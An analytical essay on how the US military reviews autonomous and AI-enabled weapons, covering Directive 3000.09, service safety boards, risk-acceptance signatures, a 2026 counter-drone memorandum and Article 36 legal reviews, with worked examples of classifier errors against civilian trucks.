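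The war in Ukraine offers some support for this argument. According to CSIS, drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, and operating a single small attack drone can take three to six people. That gives armies a strong reason to automate the coordination. In the United States, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting software system, a formal acquisition program in March 2026. CSIS adds that the White House memorandum treats AI as a layered "technology stack" and requires AI systems to be controllable, as well as the munitions they direct.

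The change may be unnecessary. The directive uses the definition of a weapon system in the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which has long included the related equipment that a weapon needs. If software picks a target and sends a drone to hit it with no operator involved, the software and the drone together are arguably an autonomous weapon system already. Saying so explicitly would still help, because a program office that buys only the software could claim that it isn't buying a weapon.

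The proposal's scope is also unclear. CSIS says the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". This is much broader than CSIS's own definition, and could include software that only plans supply routes for an artillery unit. CSIS also wants command software that can quickly add any drone the military approves, but each new drone or sensor could raise the question of whether the software needs another senior review. CSIS doesn't explain how the reviews would keep up.

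The CSIS definition would leave out most recommendation software. It keeps the condition that no human intervenes, so a program that proposes 40 targets an hour to an officer who approves each one would still not need senior review. CSIS is mainly concerned with software that acts without an operator, which it expects to arrive soon.

Just Security argues for updating the definitions but against an overhaul. It first asks the Pentagon to clarify how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be. In its example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one, and who would be responsible if the drones attacked unlawfully.

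Even in 20 minutes, a tank moving at 12 kilometres an hour could travel up to 4 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 50 square kilometres. Under the earlier assumptions, there is a 63 percent chance that this area contains something the drones would mistake for a tank. The brigade would have launched a semi-autonomous weapon that did much the same job as an autonomous one. The directive already requires limits on the time and area of an engagement, but they only have to match what commanders and operators intend. A fixed limit on the age of a sighting would be stricter.

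Just Security also wants the update to assign categories to the systems used in what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare". These AI systems plan, test and carry out actions in several steps and propose options to commanders. According to the essay, it is unclear where they fall under the directive.

This approach keeps terms that officials and contractors already use, and its point about target groups addresses a gap that the CSIS definition would leave open. But a strict limit could reclassify some existing lock-on-after-launch missiles as autonomous weapons and send them all to senior review. Just Security also offers no wording for agentic systems, though it concedes that autonomy may not lie mainly in the individual weapon in future, which is very close to CSIS's reason for wanting a new definition.

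The two proposals are compatible, and a fairly short amendment could combine the best part of each. It could limit how far and how long a weapon may search for a target group after the last sighting, and state that command software and the munitions it directs count as one weapon system. Neither change would require the term "any agent". Software that only makes recommendations would still need a separate rule, perhaps one based on how much time and independent information the person approving the target has.

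## The military services' weapon safety boards

Under MIL-STD-882E, the program building a weapon also rates its software, so the ratings need an outside check. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have safety boards that examine weapons, autonomous or not, before use. The Navy's board predates Directive 3000.09 by more than forty years.

### The Navy's board

On 29 July 1967, a rocket on the flight deck of the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal launched by accident and hit parked aircraft. The fire killed 134 sailors, injured 161 others and caused $72 million in damage. There had been a fire on another carrier, the USS Oriskany, the year before. Kratovil (1998) writes in *Department of the Navy Risk Management Program for the Safe Manufacture* that until then, safety had mainly been up to the official buying the weapon and the organisation making it, with little formal analysis or testing. The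 Navy created the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board on the recommendation of the Forrestal investigators. The board first met on 22 May 1968, to review the device that sets off the Mark 48 torpedo. Its work later expanded from explosives and fuzes to a weapon's whole life, including embedded software.

*Lessons Learned with the Application of MIL-STD-882D* (Caro, 2005) describes the Navy's board as giving an independent technical opinion on whether a program's safety work is adequate. The chair and secretariat come from the Navy's ordnance safety office. Other members come from the fleet, the Naval Safety Center, the Navy's bomb disposal and health organisations, and the commands that buy ships, aircraft and Marine Corps equipment. Under the board's charter, no member may be responsible for designing, producing or using the system under review. The U.S. Navy (2022) has since reissued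 its explosives safety manual, so some of these details may have changed.

A separate group of experts, the Software System Safety Technical Review Panel, reviews software in more detail. The board's technical panels date to the late 1980s, according to slides from an NDIA fuze conference.

Kratovil describes four reviews in an ideal program. The first comes early in research and development, when changes are still inexpensive. Others come before shipboard testing and before the technical and operational evaluations. If a program skips or compresses the usual stages, its priorities are to go before the board as early as possible and before any shipboard testing.

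The board can only make recommendations and has no authority to stop a program. However, Navy rules require an appropriate board review before a weapon goes to shipboard testing, aircraft testing or production.

The Navy has also used a fairly narrow definition of safety. *Safety Process For Navy Gun and Ammunition Systems*, a set of slides by McConkie, Bushor and Filo, defines a system safety issue as a situation in which onboard equipment puts the ship, its crew or friendly assets at risk, and excludes operational effectiveness. A gun that fires at a friendly helicopter clearly raises a safety issue under this definition, but a munition that attacks a civilian truck on land may not. The slides predate MIL-STD-882E, which requires programs to consider hazards to the public. Still, reviewers who kept the older definition might study closely whether a munition could explode in its launcher,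 but treat a mistaken attack on a civilian truck as a matter of effectiveness.

### What a program submits

The main evidence is a safety data package, which the program office writes. The Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014) sets out its contents for weapons that more than one service will use. The package describes the weapon and how it works from storage to target, including all its safety-critical functions. It summarises the hazard analyses, states which version of MIL-STD-882 the program follows, and explains how the program rates hardware and software risks. It also gives the number of hazards at each risk level, shows whether each hazard is open, closed or accepted, and includes signed documents for the accepted ones.

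The guide separates mandatory content from secondary content, which programs include where needed. The secondary content includes a brief description of what the software does, its version number, and a table of the software reviewers' open findings. These reviewers meet separately and pass their findings to the boards, so a board may see much less about a classifier than the reviewers do.

### How reviewers can use the criticality index

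The Navy board was using software ratings before the present standard existed. Caro's slides from 2005 include a matrix of control and severity that differs from the one in MIL-STD-882E in only two cells, where the Navy's matrix was stricter. Software with autonomous control over a marginal hazard had an index of 2, compared with 3 now, and influential software with a critical hazard had an index of 3, compared with 4 now.

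A second table in the slides lists the work for each level. The work at the top level includes an independent code review, a safety analysis of the code, an independent review of the tests, and tests of how the software behaves when something fails. At lower levels, analysts can limit the code analysis to the most important modules.

For a loitering munition whose classifier picks the target, reviewers could start by checking the software criticality index, which should be 1 if nothing can stop a mistaken attack and people could die. They could then ask for evidence that developers completed each task the program agreed to. A missing code review would be a finding, and to proceed without it, the program would need an official to accept the risk, which is high by default.

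Such gaps often start in the contract. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities warn that a program is likely to miss the services' safety requirements if its statement of work leaves out the safety tasks. A board may not notice until the developers have finished the software, when the omitted tasks will cost more to do.

Completed tasks are also weaker evidence of safety for a learned function, because a contractor could complete every code review for a trained classifier without anyone knowing how it would classify a combine harvester.

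### The Army, the Air Force and joint reviews

The Army has a Weapon System Safety Review Board. The Air Force has a Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board and a separate Directed Energy Weapon Certification Board, which would presumably review a laser for shooting down drones. If two or more services or other parts of the department will use a weapon, the boards review it together under the Department of Defense manual *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014, last changed in 2018). The joint review runs alongside the services' own reviews and produces a single set of findings.

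The manual counts a munition's firing, launching and controlling systems as part of the weapon, "to include safety critical software". Targeting software on a separate computer could therefore count as part of the weapon if it helps control the weapon.

A joint review must take place before fielding and operational use. The manual suggests earlier reviews around the main design reviews and acquisition decisions, and before any test that involves users. The program sends its data package at least 45 days before a meeting and a slide summary two weeks before, then has about two hours to present its case. The boards can also meet by video or telephone, or review the package by correspondence.

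The boards give the program manager a document with their findings, recommendations and reasons. It includes the position of any service's board that disagrees with the others. When the boards can't resolve a disagreement, each chair explains the risk and any limits on use that should follow, and the program manager takes the matter to the officials who can accept the risk. As a result, a weapon may be allowed on one service's ships but not on another's.

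### Comparison with the senior review

| | Safety boards | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Safety engineers, ordnance and health specialists, fleet representatives, and expert panels on software and fuzes | Senior officials, with a working group that covers policy, testing, AI and law but includes no system safety office |
| Evidence | A data package with hazard analyses, risk ratings and signed risk acceptances | A list of points to verify, mostly without specified evidence |
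| Timing | Several points, from early development to later upgrades | Before formal development and before fielding |
| Independence | Navy members can't be responsible for the system, but the program supplies the data, and in joint reviews it also pays for reviewers' labour and travel as required | The officials are outside the program office, but one of them oversees the department's purchasing |
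| Number of cases | About 55 formal reviews a year by the Navy board in the late 1990s | None by 2022, according to Horowitz, and no public count since |
| Publicity | Findings go to the program manager | Officials won't confirm which weapons they have reviewed |
| Power | Recommendations | Approval or refusal |

The boards are much better placed than the senior officials to find a technical fault. A board that handles dozens of systems a year can compare a new weapon with earlier ones, while the officials may have no earlier case to compare it with. But the boards' experience comes largely from explosives and fuzes, and it is unclear how many trained classifiers they have examined. They also have no mandate to ask whether the United States should want a weapon that picks its own targets.

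The written rules don't guarantee that the safety boards and the senior officials who approve autonomous weapons see each other's findings. The joint review manual doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, although the directive was almost two years old when the manual came out. The directive's criteria require officials to verify system safety but not to obtain the boards' findings. A program manager could attach those findings to the request for senior approval, and a careful official would ask for them.

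The under secretary for research and engineering is one link between the two processes, because that office is responsible for the joint review manual and the under secretary signs the first senior approval. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment signs the second. By then the boards should have most of their findings, so the official who knows the boards best is no longer the one signing when their work is most useful.

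### The counter-drone memorandum

On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a five-page memorandum to speed up the use of weapons and sensors against drones. It gives a central role to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which he had set up in August 2025 to lead the department's work against small drones. According to the department's press release, as carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the memorandum targets four causes of delay:

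- **Permission to operate on military networks.** The department must set up a single process within 30 days, to cut approval times for tested systems from months to days or weeks.
- **Radio spectrum.** The chief information officer must review how the department requests frequencies and recommend ways to speed this up.
- **Weapons safety.** Once a system has had a safety review in a particular configuration and for a particular use, the services may not review it again "unless a material change creates a new risk".
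- **Legal review.** Lawyers should generally finish within 10 days of receiving the information they need. ExecutiveGov adds that systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive legal review.

The memorandum also requires officials who handle requests to treat delay as an operational risk and to use relevant approvals and test results from other parts of the government. If testing indicates "low or manageable risk", they are to give interim, conditional or time-limited approval, so troops can use a system while the longer-term paperwork continues. Anyone who refuses a request must send the task force a signed explanation. If an official hasn't acted within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office.

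The task force will coordinate the safety reviews and keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). It must synchronise the reviews with a new portfolio manager for uncrewed systems, who reports directly to the department's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

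A corrected copy dated 5 November removed references to a deputy general counsel for that manager's programs. Completed legal reviews now go to the general counsel's office through the task force's legal adviser. The only change described in the copy's footnote is the removal of those references, so the rule on repeat safety reviews appears to remain in force. According to Vincent, the corrected copy also directs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

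The department has good reasons for wanting speed. Unauthorised drone flights over US bases and other sensitive sites have surged, and some reportedly involved coordinated swarms that stayed airborne for long periods. Hegseth calls small drones "the defining threat of our time". A base commander waiting for approval of a jammer has to face drones without it, and reviewers who consider only the dangers of using the jammer will overlook the danger of delay. The Navy also has little reason to repeat the Army's review of an identical system. The joint review process already aimed to avoid such duplication, and it gives priority to urgent needs. According to the release, the memorandum doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety.

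The memorandum makes refusal harder than approval. Anyone who refuses must sign an explanation and send it to a task force whose job is to get the equipment into use. The release mentions no similar duty for anyone who approves. The term "manageable" risk is also vague, since it isn't one of the four risk levels in MIL-STD-882E.

These changes matter more for counter-drone weapons than for most others. Many counter-drone weapons, such as jammers and supervised guns that defend a crewed base, can qualify for an exemption from the senior review, so the safety board may be the main independent technical check before they are used.

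### When a retrained model is a material change

The release doesn't define "material change" or specify who decides whether one has occurred. Whether the ban on repeat reviews covers a retrained classifier depends first on what "configuration" means. The joint review manual calls for software version numbers in review requests. If the version is part of the configuration, a retrained classifier is a new configuration and the ban doesn't apply. If "configuration" means only the hardware and its general software design, years of retraining could take place under one review.

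The phrase "new risk" is also ambiguous. Suppose an automatic gun guards an air base, and its classifier has to tell small drones from light aircraft. After developers retrain the classifier to recognise a new type of drone, it detects more hostile drones but mistakes 20 in 10,000 light aircraft for drones, up from 2. If each mistake led to a shoot-down, the hazard's probability would rise from remote to occasional in the standard's example ranges, and the risk would rise from serious to high. Yet the program could argue that there is no new risk, because shooting down a light aircraft was already on its list of hazards.

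The older rule for joint weapons handles this better. It requires a review when a change, including a software update, could "potentially affect the safety of the weapon". Under the memorandum, someone must conclude that a change has created a new risk before there is a review, although such risks are normally found through the review itself. Under the older rule, the boards review only the changed component and any others whose safety it affects, but they must also consider the effect on the whole system.

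The task force could fix much of this by treating every retrained model as a new configuration and giving it a short review. Developers would run the old and new versions on the same test images and report errors separately for drones, birds and crewed aircraft. Any increase in dangerous errors beyond a preset limit would count as a material change. According to ExecutiveGov, the task force adopted standard testing guidelines for counter-drone technology in March 2026, and it could add this rule to them.

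Outside scrutiny may come from the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026), which examines how far the services have followed the task force's guidance on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. The evaluation began in April, before Hegseth signed the memorandum, but the inspector general can revise its objective to cover the new rules.

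## Who accepts the remaining risk

The services' safety boards only make recommendations, so someone else has to decide whether to accept the hazards that a program couldn't remove. MIL-STD-882E calls this decision risk acceptance. Each acceptance covers one hazard at one risk level, and a named official signs it before the program exposes people, equipment or the environment to that hazard.

According to NDIA conference slides on fielding, the signature accepting a risk is valid only for a specific weapon configuration, set of operating parameters and environment. Officials accept each risk at its current level, which may be worse than the program's target if some safeguards aren't ready. One weapon may need several acceptances, because MIL-STD-882E treats tests, demonstrations and fielding as separate events. The government must keep the documents supporting each decision for the life of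 the weapon.

### The ladder of signatures

MIL-STD-882E defers to the Department of Defense's acquisition instructions on who must sign to accept the remaining risk. The department's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), requires more senior signatories for higher risk levels, which engineers derive from severity and probability.

| Risk level | Who accepts the risk | Must the user representative formally concur first? |
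|---|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive, or the defense acquisition executive | Yes |
| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer | Yes |
| Medium | The program manager | No |
| Low | The program manager | No |

A component acquisition executive is the top buying official of a service or defence agency. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment has that role for the whole department, as the defense acquisition executive. Program executive officers each oversee a group of related programs. If several services share a program, the lead service or agency accepts the risks.

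The arrangement dates back to at least March 2007, when, according to slides from another NDIA event, a Pentagon memorandum required that risks be accepted before exposure to them and that the user concur for serious and high risks. An instruction of December 2008 incorporated both rules.

The program manager alone can accept a hazard that could kill someone only if its probability is below about one in a million, because a higher probability makes the risk serious or high. This rule offers real protection, but the program's own engineers help estimate the probability, and the rule applies to each hazard separately. Suppose a munition mistakenly attacks civilian vehicles three times in a million launches. As a single hazard, this is a serious risk. But if the engineers split it into four equally likely hazards, mistaken attacks on trucks, buses, tractors and harvesters, each occurs 0.75 times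 in a million launches. The program manager can then accept all four as medium risks without the user's concurrence. A good reviewer would probably object, but the rule doesn't require adding the four risks together.

The user representative speaks for the forces that will operate the weapon and must be at the same level as the official who accepts the risk. For a test, the representative comes from the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed to the hazard. This works well for a fuze that could kill its own crew, because the representative answers for the people in danger. But if a classifier selects a civilian truck as a target, the people in danger are outside the military, and nobody in the risk-acceptance process represents them.

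### Portfolio acquisition executives

According to Army Times' *Pentagon wants calculated risk culture in weapons buying revamp* (2025), Hegseth announced in November 2025 that program executive officers would become portfolio acquisition executives with more authority to change course. The U.S. Air Force's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) gives all of the service's program executive officers the new title from 4 July 2026. The U.S. Navy has appointed interim executives for aviation, mission systems and munitions. According to the National Law Review, Army guidance of 1 October calls for an executive for autonomy with centralised authority over buying.

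These changes don't seem to affect who accepts each level of risk. Serious risks go to an official at "program executive officer-level", which fits the new executives, and the Air Force's process model uses the two titles as synonyms. The Air Force also delegates many milestone decisions to the new executives, but its notice doesn't mention risk acceptance, so high risks should still go to the component acquisition executive.

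A June 2026 copy of the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no revision of DoDI 5000.88 since 2020, though one may have been issued after June. The log lists an April 2026 change to DoDI 5000.02 but doesn't describe it. The standard's 2012 text cites that instruction as the source of the ladder, but Hales reports that Change 1 to the standard now refers to the whole 5000 series.

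Who serves as the user representative is less clear. For fielding, the standard's 2012 definition is a command designated through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the department's old process for setting military requirements. According to the change log, another process replaced that system in January 2026. The new process presumably designates a user representative too, but a program would have to check.

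The pressure on the people who sign has also changed. Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, told reporters that the reforms included a shift from compliance to "calculated risk-taking". The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* calls for the whole acquisition system to have a "mandate to accept more risk". Neither statement is specifically about mishaps, but Duffey's office can accept high risks and also signs the second senior approval of an autonomous weapon, so its attitude to risk matters to both decisions.

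Some of the proposed powers could also weaken independent advice. In January an Air Force spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that portfolio executives were responsible for results but did not directly control functions such as contracting and airworthiness. The strategy would align technical warrant holders (engineers with authority to approve technical matters) with program leadership. If that gives executives control over these engineers' work, the executive who accepts a serious risk would also manage some of the people who assess it. The user's concurrence would then matter more as an outside check.

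### Accepting a risk and approving a weapon

Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials approve a weapon with particular algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. Unlike risk acceptance under MIL-STD-882E, this approval doesn't involve signing a list of rated hazards, and the same offices sign whether the remaining risks are low or high.

Both documents let the people who sign decide what is "acceptable". MIL-STD-882E requires the program to record each decision in its hazard tracking system, but DoD Directive 3000.09 doesn't require the reviewers to record what level of unintended engagements they found acceptable.

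The directive defines failure broadly, to include human error, decoys, jamming and unanticipated battlefield situations as well as malfunctions. Reviewers can therefore ask about an enemy who paints military markings on civilian trucks, even if the program's engineers never listed that as a hazard. They can also refuse a weapon after officials have signed to accept the risk of every listed hazard.

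The two decisions also reopen for different reasons. If retraining makes mistaken attacks more frequent, the risk may rise a level and need acceptance by a more senior official under MIL-STD-882E, but the weapon might not go back for senior review under Directive 3000.09. If the program instead adapts the munition to attack radars, the new targets could require another senior review even if no hazard gets worse.

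### One hazard, from the test range to farmland

Suppose a loitering munition's classifier sometimes mistakes a civilian truck for a military one, and desert tests suggest that this causes a mistaken attack once in 2,000 launches. The hazard could kill people and its probability is remote, so the risk is serious under MIL-STD-882E.

The program manager should know about the hazard if the engineers have recorded it. A program office might argue that a mistaken attack isn't a mishap, but Change 1 makes that harder to argue. Hales quotes a revised foreword that commits the department to "mitigating risk of civilian harm" and lists civilian harm planning among the disciplines that should use the standard. If the office leaves the hazard out, nobody formally accepts the risk. If the hazard is on record, the program manager must report its status at technical reviews but can't accept the risk,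 because it is serious.

The portfolio acquisition executive knowingly accepts the remaining risk, with the concurrence of a user representative of equal standing. This acceptance covers a rate of one mistaken attack in 2,000 launches over desert, with the version of the classifier that the testers used.

The senior reviewers may know much less. Before development, they must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets, including civilian trucks, but the directive doesn't require them to see the error rate, which probably doesn't exist yet. They may learn more before fielding, because DoDI 5000.88 requires fielding decisions to address the status of all serious and high risks. It is unclear whether the second senior approval counts as a fielding decision. If it does, the reviewers should learn about the truck hazard and who accepted its risk. The rule wouldn't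 require this if the program had rated the risk medium.

Suppose a commander sends 200 of these munitions over farmland at harvest time. The directive requires commanders to use a weapon consistently with its design, testing, training and approval. They must also take appropriate care and follow the weapon's safety rules, which cover significant mishap risks. If those rules warn that the testers used only desert scenes, a commander who launches anyway has knowingly accepted the hazard for that attack. Without such a warning, the commander is relying on the executive's signature without knowing that the testing covered only desert scenes.

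At the desert rate, 200 launches have about a 10 percent chance of causing at least one mistaken attack. If the farm vehicles raise the rate to one mistaken attack per 100 launches, that chance rises to about 87 percent. The risk is then high, so the portfolio executive no longer has the authority to accept it, and the program needs a new acceptance. Until someone recognises the higher rate, nobody has knowingly accepted the risk to the people driving those vehicles.

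### What a waiver leaves in place

A waiver of the senior review removes the senior officials from this sequence. The rules for who accepts risk come from a separate instruction, so the portfolio executive must still accept the truck hazard and the user representative must still concur. The commander's duty of care and the services' duties on testing, safety and legal review also remain.

The waiver removes an outside check on whether the program has met those duties. It also removes the directive's only express requirement to account for risks to non-targets, because that requirement is in the section on senior review. The rules on avoiding unintended engagements still apply, so the program must try to prevent attacks on civilian trucks.

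DoD Directive 3000.09 doesn't require the deputy secretary of defense to verify any of the review criteria before granting a waiver. It also doesn't require anyone to tell the commander that the weapon did not go through the review.

### Whether anyone is responsible

After an attack on a civilian truck, everyone involved could truthfully defend their own decision. The program manager sent the risk to the right official, and the executive accepted it only for use in the desert. The senior reviewers approved the weapon without approving a specific error rate, and the commander used it as its manual described. This arrangement arguably spreads responsibility so widely that no one holds it. Each signature also makes the next one easier to give, because the next official can assume that someone else has done the difficult checking. The argument is stronger for a learned function, since no engineer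 wrote the rule that led the weapon to treat the truck as a target.

The services have made a similar complaint about their own buying system. The Navy describes its new portfolio executives as a way of "doing away with fragmented accountability". It means accountability for delivering equipment, not for deaths, but a portfolio executive also accepts serious risks, so the reform could at least make it clearer who is responsible for accepting risk at that level.

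Each official makes a different decision. The acquisition executive decides whether the remaining error rate is tolerable, the senior officials decide whether the department should have this weapon for this mission, and the commander decides whether to use it at a particular place and time. No one person is well placed to make all three, because a program manager can't predict everywhere troops will fight and a commander can't repeat the classifier's tests. Approval by one official doesn't excuse carelessness by a later one, because the directive's duty of care applies to anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon.

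The reply gives persuasive reasons for requiring several signatures, but it depends on each official knowing what the others decided and on what conditions. That condition fails in the farmland case. The executive accepted the risk only for desert, the senior approval might have covered any open terrain, and the commander may have seen neither document.

The department could fix much of this without requiring another signature. The senior approval could list each remaining serious or high risk and the environment for which an official accepted it, and the manual could repeat the list for commanders. Major programs already have to keep a document that summarises their safety risks and the outside safety reviews they need. The document must also include information for users, but DoDI 5000.88 describes this as help with receiving and maintaining the system, not deciding where to use it.

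## Legal review and the order of the three reviews

Before the military acquires a weapon, a lawyer must give an opinion on whether it is consistent with domestic law, treaties and the law of war. This legal review is meant to catch weapons that pass every safety check but are still unlawful. For example, a laser built to blind people permanently might never harm its own crew, but a treaty prohibits it however troops use it.

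Three directives require a legal review. *The Defense Acquisition System* (2020), a Department of Defense directive, requires an authorised attorney to review the intended acquisition of any weapon. DoD Directive 2311.01, on the law of war, requires a review of every new or modified weapon, according to *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a Lieber Institute article by Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough. Directive 3000.09 repeats the requirement for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so a munition that is exempt from the senior review because an operator selects each target still needs a legal review. The Department of War's index, *DoW Issuances*, still listed all three directives in August 2026.

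Each service has its own regulation for legal reviews, according to answers the Department of Defense (2017) gave a Stockholm research institute. In the Army and Navy, the judge advocate general, the service's senior uniformed lawyer, is responsible for the reviews. The Air Force has a similar arrangement, except that its general counsel reviews weapons from special access programs, which have extra secrecy rules. The U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019) covers any weapon the Army intends to develop or buy, including off-the-shelf products. If two services want the same weapon, each needs its own review, though their lawyers often share opinions.

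### Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Many countries are parties, but the United States is not. McKee and Colclough write that Article 36 isn't generally considered customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. *Artificial intelligence and the article 36 legal review* (Buchan, 2026) examines Article 36 reviews of weapons that use AI.

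McKee and Colclough think other commitments may imply a similar duty, since a state that has promised not to use unlawful weapons must find out which weapons are unlawful. American practice is also older than the article. During the First World War, Army lawyers found new armour-piercing ammunition lawful, but pilots hesitated to use it because they feared what the Germans might do to them if they were captured.

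Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, but US policy doesn't specifically require a review of new methods. The Department of Defense says its lawyers advise on them where appropriate. Whether software gets a review therefore depends heavily on how each service defines a weapon. The Army's 1979 regulation, since replaced, limited a weapon system to components with a direct injuring or damaging effect. A Navy instruction from 2011 included any component the weapon needs to operate. An image classifier on a separate computer fits the Navy's wording much better, and a program that only recommends targets to a headquarters may fit neither.

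### What the lawyer asks

The Pentagon's law of war manual gives the reviewer three questions:

1. Is the weapon's intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury, also known as unnecessary suffering?
2. Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate?
3. Does it belong to a class of weapons that the law specifically prohibits?

If the answer to all three questions is no, the reviewer also considers whether the law restricts how troops may use this type of weapon and compares any restrictions with the planned use.

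For a loitering munition with an ordinary explosive warhead, the first and third questions are usually easy to answer. The second, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, is harder, but the standard for prohibition is high. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate if using it would necessarily violate the rules on distinguishing military targets from civilians or on keeping civilian harm proportionate. A munition that sometimes attacks the wrong truck probably isn't inherently indiscriminate, because a commander could still use it lawfully where there are no civilian trucks.

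The department leaves most other questions about targeting to the people who plan and carry out an attack. This makes sense for a rifle, because the lawyer can't know whom a soldier will shoot at, and the soldier can tell a farmer from a fighter at least some of the time. But if a munition picks its own target, its classifier makes part of that distinction, and nobody can properly review the munition's planned use without knowing how well the classifier does this.

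Suppose a classifier recognises 95 percent of military trucks and mistakes 1 percent of civilian trucks for military ones. The munition attacks the first truck that it labels as military. If a fraction m of the trucks in the area are military, the probability that it attacks a military truck is

0.95m / (0.95m + 0.01(1 − m)).

In a desert where half the trucks are military, the probability that a truck classified as military is actually military is about 99 percent. On a road where one truck in 100 is military, it is about 49 percent, so the munition is slightly more likely to attack a civilian truck than a military one. The classifier's error rates are the same in both places.

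A lawyer who hears only that the classifier is "95 percent accurate" can't judge its planned use. The lawyer needs both error rates, the terrain and weather in which testers measured them, and an estimate of what else will be in the area. Only testers can supply the error rates. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* makes the general point that a reviewer must be able to foresee a weapon's effects in its normal or expected use, but AI performance can be unreliable and hard to evaluate.

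Department-wide policy generally doesn't specify what information the lawyer must see. The Navy's 2011 instruction required a detailed account of how the Navy would use the weapon, test data, and a comparison of its accuracy with that of similar weapons that lawyers had already reviewed. The Army's 1979 regulation required a general description, including the weapon's mission and "terminal ballistic effects", meaning what it does when it hits. That would help a lawyer assess a new bullet, but it wouldn't show how often a classifier misidentifies a vehicle.

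According to the Department of Defense, the attorney who reviews a weapon generally can't attach conditions to its use when acting alone. The attorney can advise the department to adopt training, doctrine or rules of engagement, but other people write these, often for a whole class of weapons.

### The three reviews on one timeline

The rules for the legal, safety and senior reviews are in separate documents, but for a loitering munition that needs all three, the order is roughly this:

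| Stage | Legal review | System safety | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept and early research | Lawyers may advise; the Army's regulation already covers intended development | Engineers identify hazards and start rating the software | None |
| Before formal development | Preliminary review | Hazard analyses continue, ideally with an early safety board review | First approval |
| Development and testing | Lawyers gather information for the final opinion | Developers do the required software work; officials accept risks before tests expose people to them | None |
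| Before fielding | Final review | Safety boards give their findings; officials accept the remaining risks | Second approval |
| In service | Legal advisers help commanders plan particular operations | The program tracks hazards and reassesses any that prove worse than expected | No scheduled review, but monitoring should continue |
| Later modification (what reopens the review) | Department policy calls for review of modified weapons; in the Army, a substantial change in intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the old opinion | A higher risk needs a new acceptance; for joint weapons, a change that could affect safety goes back to the boards | A substantial change in algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures that takes the weapon outside its approval |

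The three reviews also differ in what they ask and how they can end:

| | Legal review | System safety | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the law prohibit this weapon or restrict its use? | What harm could it cause unintentionally, and is the remaining risk acceptable? | Should the department develop or field this autonomous weapon? |
| Main evidence | A description of the weapon, its planned use and effects, and any test data the lawyer obtains | Hazard analyses, software ratings, and records of the analysis and testing | Whatever the officials accept as proof of the directive's criteria, including a legal review |
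| Possible outcomes | Lawful, lawful with specific restrictions, or prohibited, perhaps with advice | Recommendations from the boards, then acceptance of each risk or more work to reduce it | Approval or refusal, unless the deputy secretary waives the review |

### Where gaps can open

The senior review expressly relies on the legal review, but the Department of Defense requires officials to verify only that lawyers have "completed" it. Even an unfavourable opinion would satisfy the literal wording. In practice, such an opinion should stop the weapon before the senior review, because the services may support only weapons that are consistent with the law. A more realistic problem is a favourable opinion based on thin evidence. The general counsel's office coordinates on the legal review and could point out that weakness, but the directive doesn't require the officials to check which tests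 the lawyer relied on.

The legal review depends on test results, but no department-wide rule requires the lawyer to see the safety engineers' hazard records. Those records may also omit the risk to civilians, which the lawyer most needs to know. The Department of Defense's acquisition directive requires programs to manage hazards under MIL-STD-882E, but it describes the aim as minimising injury to service members and damage to their equipment. An engineer who followed that wording might study premature explosions carefully and never measure how often the classifier mistakes a civilian truck for a military one. But MIL-STD-882E also covers hazards to the public, so a lawyer would have good grounds to ask for that error rate.

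Another gap appears when a munition has been tested only in the desert and a commander uses it over farmland. Suppose the reviewing lawyer found it lawful for attacks on military vehicles "in open terrain". That opinion may still be correct, since the lawyer was deciding whether the weapon could ever be lawful, but it is almost no help in deciding whether this attack is lawful. The commander's own legal adviser has to work that out, and may know only that the weapon passed its review.

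The list of risks and environments already suggested for the weapon's manual would also help here if it included the classifier's error rates and were sent to the legal advisers of units that receive the weapon. Legal opinions are generally confidential, but department lawyers already share them with one another.

Modifications are harder to handle because each review is triggered by different conditions. McKee and Colclough describe a scenario from a May 2025 symposium in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the sensors of autonomous weapons stop recognising them. The program retrains the classifier on pictures of tanks with tyres. The weapons can then find the tanks, but they might also attack a farmer's heap of animal feed covered with old tyres.

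Under the Army's test, the program could argue that the old legal opinion still holds, since the weapon is still meant to destroy tanks and its warhead has the same effects. The department's broader wording on modified weapons supports getting a new opinion. New tests might reveal a higher risk that an official has to accept, and the enemy's new countermeasure might mean repeating the senior review. The same update could therefore need three senior signatures but no new legal opinion, or a new legal opinion but not the three signatures.

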